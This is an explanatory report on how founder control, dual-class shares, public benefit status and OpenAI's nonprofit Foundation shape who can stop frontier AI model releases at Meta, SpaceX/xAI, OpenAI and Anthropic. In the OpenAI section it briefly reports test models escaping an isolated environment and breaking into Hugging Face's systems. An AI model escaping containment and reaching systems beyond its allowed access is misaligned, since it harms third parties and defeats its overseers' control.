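# Founder Control and Mission-Bound Structures in the Governance of Frontier AI Companies

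## Who controls a company, and why it matters for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Four of the American companies that build them have unusual rules about who is in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

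Meta and SpaceX are under founder control, meaning that one founder, or a small group of founders, holds enough votes to outvote the other owners. OpenAI has a mission-bound structure, a legal arrangement that gives power over a company to a body with a public purpose, whose members have no claim on the profits. Anthropic has elements of both.

Who controls a company matters more when its product could cause serious harm. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Company law largely determines who at each company decides whether to train or release the next model, and who can overrule them.

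### From a shareholder's vote to a model's release

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board chooses the chief executive, who runs the business. At an AI company, running the business includes deciding how much computing power to use for training a model and when to release it to customers.

Shareholders own a company but have limited say in how it is run. OpenAI's business, Meta and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, while SpaceX is a Texas one. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Every state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. So a shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot order the company to withhold it.

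Shareholders with enough votes can replace a company's directors. Delaware lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause, subject to some exceptions. One exception applies when a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then vote those directors out without cause. The Trust's power at Anthropic depends on this rule. The Trust holds the only share of a class that elects most of the board, so the other shareholders cannot remove its choices without cause.

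Company policy determines the chief executive's authority over model releases. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designated alternate then decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board.

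The chain can also fail in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

### Votes without ownership

A share normally combines a claim on the company's profits with a vote, and a company can pull the two apart. The usual tool is the super-voting share, which carries more votes than an ordinary share, often ten to one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's part of the total vote is then

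10f / (10f + (1 − f)) = 10f / (1 + 9f)

which passes one half once f is above 1/11, or about 9% of the company. Zuckerberg's real position is close to this simple model. He owns 13% of Meta, for which the formula gives 60% of the votes, and Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, put the true figure one point higher.

Founders with super-voting shares can still be diluted, because f falls each time the company issues ordinary voting shares to buy another firm or pay its staff. Issuing nonvoting shares instead avoids this. Meta approved a class of nonvoting shares in October 2026, and Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, pointed out that Zuckerberg can now pay for acquisitions, recruit top AI talent and raise cash without weakening his control. Of the companies discussed here, Anthropic has gone furthest in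 separating votes from economic ownership. Its co-founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. New stock cannot dilute that vote.

None of this is unique to AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

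A listed company is a "controlled company" if one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, and stock exchanges relax some rules for it. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a controlled company on Nasdaq does not need a majority of independent directors (roughly, those without a job at the company or close ties to it) or a pay committee of independent directors. Companies where one party already has the most power can therefore go without this check. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both contain the label, and SpaceX adds that it intends to use the exemptions.

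### What directors owe, and to whom

Votes decide who sits on a board, and legal duties limit what directors may do. Delaware directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note, describes directors as agents for the stockholders. But under the business judgment rule, explained in the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts seldom second-guess directors who act loyally and carefully. A Meta director who wanted to withhold a profitable but risky model could probably do so without being held liable, if there was an honest case that restraint served the stockholders in the long run.

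A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a different duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both PBCs. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

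The balancing duty legally protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit, but does little to compel a board that doesn't. Directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit or to those the company harms. A balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not so poor that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director "interested". Where there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so, which lets the company shield its directors from paying damages.

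Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need a minimum stake: 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, thought Anthropic might list at more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, 2% of the shares would be worth $20 billion, so going public would cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 10,000. A mid-sized pension fund can meet the lower threshold, but a safety organisation with no shares cannot sue this way, however good its evidence. It may not see the company's own account of its record either, since a PBC must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

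Benefit status has also become easier to drop. When Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, a PBC needed the approval of 90% of its stock to convert to an ordinary company. The threshold fell to two-thirds in 2015 and, in 2020, to a simple majority unless the charter sets a higher bar, according to Ropes & Gray's *Taking a Fresh Look at Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The law firm also observed that investors in growing companies had often pushed PBCs to convert before they would invest. Under the default rule, a founder with a friendly board and more than half the votes could end the commitment without any other shareholder's approval. xAI, which Musk set up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, gave up the status in May 2024. The change became public only the next year, when CNBC reported on the state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly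 Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

### Charities, purpose trusts and attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its purpose, which for the OpenAI Foundation is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. Since there is no owner who can sue when directors neglect that purpose, the state attorney general supervises them. This supervision can affect a company's decisions. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and Altman told employees that the decision followed discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Value the Markets reported in *OpenAI reverses course*. When the company restructured that October, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that put in writing the Foundation's power over the directors and its committee's power to halt a release.

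Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a less common kind of trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so its terms have to give someone else the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's version, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that under the 2023 terms the company itself could enforce it, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the equity for long enough. They also wrote that the founders wanted such a body because the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies from outside did not yet restrain AI companies.

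### Insulation and answerability

Arguments about these structures often merge the question of whether outside shareholders can remove or pressure the decision-maker with the question of whether the decision-maker answers to anyone else. A founder with 61% of the votes and a chief executive with a charity-appointed board are both insulated from outside shareholders, but only the chief executive could be dismissed.

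The four companies can be compared by how insulated their leaders are and whom those leaders answer to. At Meta, Zuckerberg is almost wholly insulated and answers only to the courts and regulators that any large company faces. Musk is in the same position at SpaceX, and therefore at xAI, and is further protected because the ten-vote shares he controls elect a majority of the board on their own. At OpenAI, Altman is legally insulated from investors but answers to the Foundation, although according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the business. Anthropic's leaders are insulated from public shareholders and answer to a board whose majority the Trust elects, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

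Supporters of founder control argue that investors want quick returns, while a leader they cannot remove can spend years on research that has not yet made money, or turn down a product that would be profitable but dangerous. Opponents answer that the same protection lets one person's view of the risk decide for everyone, including the many people who never bought shares and would have judged it differently. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter commentary, makes both points about Anthropic. They are compatible, because a leader protected from investors can be either more or less careful than investors would like. The outcome depends on what the leader believes about the danger, and on whether anyone can step in if that belief is wrong.

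Giving control to a mission-bound body replaces the founder's judgment with that of trustees or charity directors, who may also be wrong or too close to the company. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well anyone governs them.

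### Four questions to ask of each company

Labels like "nonprofit control" and "public benefit" leave most of this open. Four more practical questions get at it.

1. Who can remove the chief executive? Formally this is nearly always the board, so the answer turns on who elects the directors and who can vote them out. Where the chief executive holds the votes himself, a board that dismissed him might not last long.

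2. Who can stop a release? This takes written authority, and it also takes someone who hears about the danger in time and is willing to act on it.

3. Who can change these rules? A safeguard is only as durable as the procedure for amending it. When Meta created its non-voting shares, a special committee of independent directors recommended the plan, and then seven holding companies of Zuckerberg's, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the new charter by written consent. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the law required no other shareholder's approval, and the company held no meeting.

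4. Who can go to court if the mission is ignored? Union pension funds and other stockholders have sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware over that same plan, which they say would let him sell billions of dollars in shares while cementing his control, as described in Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Their complaint concerns their own votes and money. They could not have accused Meta of betraying a public mission, because an ordinary corporation has no such mission in law.

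## The legal documents of Meta and of SpaceX, xAI's owner

Meta and SpaceX both have Class A shares with one vote each, which the public can buy, and Class B shares with ten votes each, nearly all of which belong to the founder. The 1/11 threshold for half the votes assumes that the founder owns all of the Class B shares and nothing else. In practice founders own some of each class and other people own a little Class B, so the working formula is

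founder's share of the votes = (a + 10b) / (A + 10B)

where a and b are the founder's Class A and Class B shares, and A and B are all the shares of each class.

### Counting the votes

Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 Zuckerberg had voting power over 0.6 million of the company's 2,196 million Class A shares and 341.8 million of its 342.4 million Class B shares. Under the formula, these shares carry 60.8% of the votes, although they make up 13.5% of all shares. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, almost half as many shares as it has now, to reduce his voting power to 50%. Since October it has been able to issue nonvoting shares instead, which do not reduce his percentage of the votes.

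Musk's figure is harder to establish. Published numbers range from 79% to 85%, mostly because they count different things. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its shares began trading in June, contains three of these numbers.

| Musk's share of the votes | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 85.1% | Before the listing | His shares, plus 350 million Class B shares he could get by exercising options |
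| 84.4% | After the listing | The same |
| 82.4% | After the listing | Only shares that already exist |
| About 79% | Before the listing | Probably leaves out 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares |

The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave the last figure alongside an ownership stake of about 42%, and explained neither. Both very likely exclude Musk's restricted shares, since SpaceX's pre-listing counts without those shares give 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity. Musk keeps the restricted shares only if he meets performance and other conditions, but he can already vote them, so 82.4% is the better measure of his control. With the restricted shares included, he owned about 46% of SpaceX after the listing.

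Musk bears nearly half of any fall in SpaceX's value, while Zuckerberg bears about a seventh of any fall in Meta's.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI's first charter, as a Nevada benefit corporation, committed it to a "material positive impact on society and the environment", as The Decoder reported. Nevada law also required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report, which is more than Delaware asks of Anthropic or OpenAI. The stated purpose was very general, though, and did not mention AI. When xAI dropped the status in 2024, as MediaPost noted, Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI.

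On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. In its accounts SpaceX treated both acquisitions as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

The AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Musk announced in May 2026 that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). In its June filing, SpaceX still used "xAI" for a subsidiary, X.AI Holdings LLC, and called the business its AI segment.

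In its prospectus, SpaceX still describes Grok, its family of AI models, as a pillar of "our mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe". But SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and its directors have no legal duty to balance this mission against profit.

### Who can remove the founder

Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can then replace the board because his votes alone decide every seat. A determined board would therefore have a short period in which to act before he used his votes. As a controlled company, Meta does not need a majority of independent directors, but it has chosen to have one, and 11 of its 12 nominees in 2026 counted as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

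Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he held 91.6% of the Class B shares after the listing. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, as saying that the clause "is not common". Founders with voting control usually let the board decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, and rely on their power to replace the board.

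The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors on their own, rounded up, which makes five of the eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk would win any vote today without it, but it would matter a great deal if he sold much of his stake. A Class B share turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, and people other than Musk hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs, he could sell more than nine-tenths of his stake, leaving him with about 3.6% of the company, and still have a majority of the Class B shares. He would have only about 22% of the general vote, but he could still elect most of the board, and nobody could dismiss him without his agreement.

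In a letter to SpaceX three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to the combination of ten-vote shares and a separate right to most board seats. It described them as two departures from good practice that reinforce each other.

Pension funds had already written to SpaceX in May. According to Fortune (2026), they appealed to the principle of "one share, one vote" and pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself. They also objected to the controlled-company exemptions from the rules on independent directors.

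The point about dismissal is correct according to SpaceX's own figures. The point about independence needs a qualification, because SpaceX's board judged five of its eight members independent at the listing. But the company does use the exemption for its pay and nominations committee, where one of the three seats went to Antonio Gracias, an investor the board did not class as independent. Musk's votes can also remove any of the eight directors.

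Zuckerberg's control is less absolute over the long run because he has no separate class of board seats. But if the Class B shares fall below half of the total vote, Meta's board will automatically switch to three-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election each year. Outside shareholders would then need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board, even if they won every contest.

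### Who can stop a release

In both companies, the founder or someone who reports to him is responsible for managing risk. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's board oversees risk, but management is directly responsible for assessing and managing it. The audit committee's main duties concern the accounts and legal compliance.

Meta's board is somewhat more involved on paper. In 2025 it set up a risk and strategy committee, and its lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, told shareholders that the board had overseen the development of frontier models. He did not mention a power to stop a model, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. If either company's board forbade a release, the founder receiving that order could replace the directors.

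Meta's 2026 annual meeting offers some evidence on whether ordinary shareholders would do better if they had the votes. A proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data in AI won 10.2% of the vote, and a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots won 6.6%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against both, the attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after the meeting imply support of roughly 30% and 20% among everyone else. Both proposals would probably have failed under one share, one vote. They asked for far less than a halt to a model, so I would not expect Meta's outside investors to push for a halt.

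### Who can change the rules

Meta's outside shareholders disagree with its founder about the voting structure itself. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a resolution published by PRI and voted on at the same meeting, asked the board to phase out unequal votes within seven years or another period it could justify. The resolution failed with 26.5% of the overall vote, but on the same assumption about Zuckerberg's votes, at least 78% of the other votes were in favour. It would have been only a request to the board even if it had passed.

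Meta's board opposed the resolution, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. That may be right, and share-price studies provide relevant evidence, but the vote shows that most of the investors who are supposed to benefit are not persuaded.

SpaceX has made it harder for shareholders to get a vote on a proposal. A shareholder must have held either $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Everyone except Musk together has less than 18%, so no shareholder can meet the second requirement without soliciting him. Any change to the rights of the Class B shares also needs the separate approval of the Class B holders, which again means Musk.

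Neither founder's power has a set end date. SpaceX's Class B shares lose their extra votes if the owner sells them or pledges them to a lender. The charter makes exceptions for transfers to family members, certain trusts and estate planning, so the votes could pass to Musk's heirs. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities. It has also authorised 10 billion nonvoting Class C shares, which it can use to pay for acquisitions without diluting his voting power.

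### Who can go to court

The two companies differ most in who can bring a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf against directors who have harmed it. Meta is still a Delaware corporation, and a Delaware stockholder needs no minimum stake to bring one. At SpaceX, a shareholder or group needs 3% of all the shares, which was about $53 billion of stock at the listing price of $135. Apart from Musk, the only person listed in the prospectus with more than 5% of either class of shares was Gracias, whose investment funds hold nearly 4% of the company.

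A group that did reach 3% would face further obstacles, which SpaceX set out in the same filing:

- The case goes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration in Houston if a court refuses to send it there.
- Shareholders give up the right to a jury, and cannot sue as a class unless the company agrees.
- Texas law presumes that the directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The shareholder has to rebut that and also prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

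The last rule matters most for AI safety. If SpaceX's directors carelessly let a dangerous model out and the company lost billions, a shareholder who proved carelessness would still lose the case, because carelessness is not on the list. The same test applies to contracts in which a director has a personal interest, such as a deal between SpaceX and another of Musk's companies.

SpaceX warned investors that a court could find the jury waiver or the arbitration clause unenforceable. But Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, expects the rules to work as intended. In most cases, "there isn't going to be a lawsuit," she said in TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026). She contrasted this with Delaware, where until a few years ago courts gave closer scrutiny to founders who took extra votes.

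Like Meta, SpaceX has no legal public mission that anyone could sue to enforce. xAI's original status might have given weak grounds for such a suit, but that status lapsed two years before the listing.

### What still limits a controlling founder

At Meta, the founder's duties to the other shareholders still constrain him, as the Delaware lawsuit over its nonvoting shares shows. These duties protect investors from a founder who enriches himself at their expense. But a founder does not obviously breach them by taking a large risk with the public's safety if he honestly believes it will pay off for all shareholders.

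Lenders are in a stronger position in one respect, because they get paid whatever the shareholders decide. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its listing, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (The Daily Record, *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share*, 2026). Shortly beforehand, Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds were already committed to repaying debts and buying radio spectrum, leaving less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. Debt can therefore slow a founder's plans, although a lender worried about repayment may also want revenue sooner, which would favour an early release.

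Lenders are unlikely to gain control of either company. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million Class B shares as security for loans, but he would keep well over half of Meta's votes even if he lost all of those shares. Musk would give up nine-tenths of the votes attached to any SpaceX Class B shares he pledged.

No share class can stop staff from leaving. By April 2026, Musk was the only xAI co-founder still at the company. Shareholders can also leave by selling their shares, but Lipton argued that SpaceX had weakened this form of pressure by lobbying Nasdaq to loosen its rules on adding companies to an index. Funds that track an index must hold the companies in it, whatever their managers think of the chief executive.

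Public law can constrain a founder even when shareholders cannot. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, accused Musk of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the accusation, paid $20 million and had to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. In March 2026 a jury found against him over two statements about his purchase of Twitter, and he has challenged the verdict. Both cases concerned what he told investors, and comparable limits on the release of an AI model would have to come from AI law.

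## The legal documents of OpenAI

A charity controls OpenAI, just as Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, dates from 2015 and chooses the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. This arrangement took its present form on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured the business so that investors could hold conventional shares in it.

### The share that carries control

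Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation when the restructuring closed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Stokel-Walker still gave the Foundation's stake as 26% in November 2026.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. OpenAI set out the holder's rights in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still control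 the board. Zuckerberg could not do this, because his votes come from the shares he owns.

Selling its stake would still make it easier for other shareholders to remove the directors the Foundation chose. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This rule is in the certificate of incorporation, and *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) drew attention to it. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds of all the shares would be enough, with or without Microsoft. Investors could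 then remove directors they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the restructuring, and each obtained a similar list of commitments in return. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware has an interest because its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, who in this case are "all of humanity".

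The most unusual commitment concerns safety and security issues. On these, the usual balancing duty does not apply, and OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The rule is both a promise to two states and part of the business's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors directly.

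The rule has two weaknesses. A director who wants to release a risky model can usually justify the release by the mission, for example by arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. The certificate also does not define "safety and security decisions", as Bracy noted. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

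A second group of conditions protects the Safety and Security Committee. It must remain a committee of the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the business. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that describes the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know exactly which actions need the committee's approval.

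The agreement also gives California time to react before the structure changes. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or the relocation of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information does not count. But the attorney general has only a right to notice, and would have to go to court to stop a plan.

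In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the conditions with what was publicly known about OpenAI's conduct. Checking several of the conditions requires information that OpenAI has not released.

| Commitment | Position in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| The business gives the Foundation the staff, research and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements | No public sign of any staff for overseeing the business; the Foundation had no chief executive |
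| Most directors of the business are independent, in the judgment of that same board | Altman was the only executive on the board, but most directors had business ties that could affect their judgment |
| The business publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report yet; the first was due soon |
| Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior executives every quarter | No public information about the meetings |
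| The business adopts the OpenAI Charter, with its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first | The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with little indication of how the company regarded the promise |

The reporting commitment goes well beyond Delaware's default for a public benefit corporation. The promise to help a competitor is weaker than it looks, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's commitment to adopt the Charter, but *Not For Private Gain* argued that the promise would legally bind the business only if it were in the certificate.

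### How a model gets released

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Altman or his delegate then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can let that decision stand, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or halt the release.

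The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company has already decided. But a delay burdens the company much less than a refusal would, and as Not For Private Gain noted, the public does not know when or why the committee asked for either delay.

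The committee depends on the company for information, and its members are part-time directors. Some dangers also arise before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The committee's power to require safety measures seems broad enough to cover testing as well as release. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures of isolation. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

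OpenAI's own thresholds provide less guidance than they should. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The framework set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. But OpenAI designated Astra, a model it had not yet released, as having critical cyber capabilities before adding those safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and take steps to slow training in the meantime. Without a written standard for such a model, the committee would have had to rely on its own judgment. Its right to halt a release even if the thresholds allow it is most useful in cases like this.

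### Nine directors on two boards

At the restructuring, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

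Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 as the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. He and Kolter attend meetings of the business's board as nonvoting observers. His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline and meets Delaware's wording of the condition. Under California's wording, "at least one current" director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. That could mean that one of the seven directors on both boards had to leave the business's board, which none of them did.

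Christiano has been willing to criticise OpenAI publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. He and Kolter also serve on the Safety and Security Committee, which is smaller than the 11-member board, so their two votes carry more weight there.

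Nine directors serve on both boards, and they can easily outvote the others on the full Foundation board. If the Foundation considered replacing the directors of the business, those nine would be voting on their own seats. The attorneys general tried to deal with this conflict by requiring annual training for the shared directors on what they owe to each board's organization. Outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of the business give the training.

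The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026 the equity was worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. A 1% change in the value of its year-end equity would have been about $1.4 billion, or about 34 times as much.

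In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, presented this link as a strength, arguing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money the Foundation will have for philanthropy. His argument also points to a possible gap in the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The rule forbids them to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But if the Foundation's money pays for work that benefits humanity, a director could sincerely treat a higher share price as part of the mission.

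The rights to further shares are very probably a warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which implies a company worth over $5 trillion even if it issues no new shares. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage speed when the public might be better served by caution. The long period gives the Foundation a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company. But the warrant pays nothing below its threshold, whether OpenAI narrowly misses it or collapses, so it tends to reward risk-taking.

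### The dispute over whether the control is real

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" when OpenAI announced the restructuring. He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, and compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*).

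Ellen Aprill views the settlement more favourably. She told Stokel-Walker that it offers stronger protections than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants and had little meaningful control over the business. But she shares some of Weissman's concern about the people involved. With so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

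OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control. Taylor described the new structure as maintaining "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That claim is fair when OpenAI is compared with Meta and SpaceX, where no committee outside the founder's control can halt a model.

Weissman and Aprill partly use different baselines. He asks whether the Foundation acts like an independent charity, while she compares the result with the plan that OpenAI abandoned. Not For Private Gain made both comparisons and also compared the outcome with OpenAI's previous structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly and had the right to govern AGI itself. It judged the outcome much better than the abandoned plan but a significant step down from the previous structure.

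Kolter's testimony that the committee did hold up models counts against a literal reading of Weissman's charge, but Taylor's testimony at the same trial supports the broader concern. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation has real legal power over the business, but only two members of its board do not also sit on the company's board, and Taylor, its chair, sees safety as mainly the company's job.

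### Who can remove Altman and change the rules

The board of the business can dismiss Altman as chief executive, and the Foundation can also remove him by replacing that board. The two boards have nearly the same members, including Altman. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors to join them. Altman is still easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk, because he has no block of votes he could use to replace the directors afterwards. However, staff and investors could press for his return, as they did in 2023.

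The rules vary in how hard they are to change. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or weaken the Class N rights. With few exceptions, it also needs that approval to create new shares with the right to vote for directors. The Foundation could give up the Class N stock if its board agreed, although this would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice.

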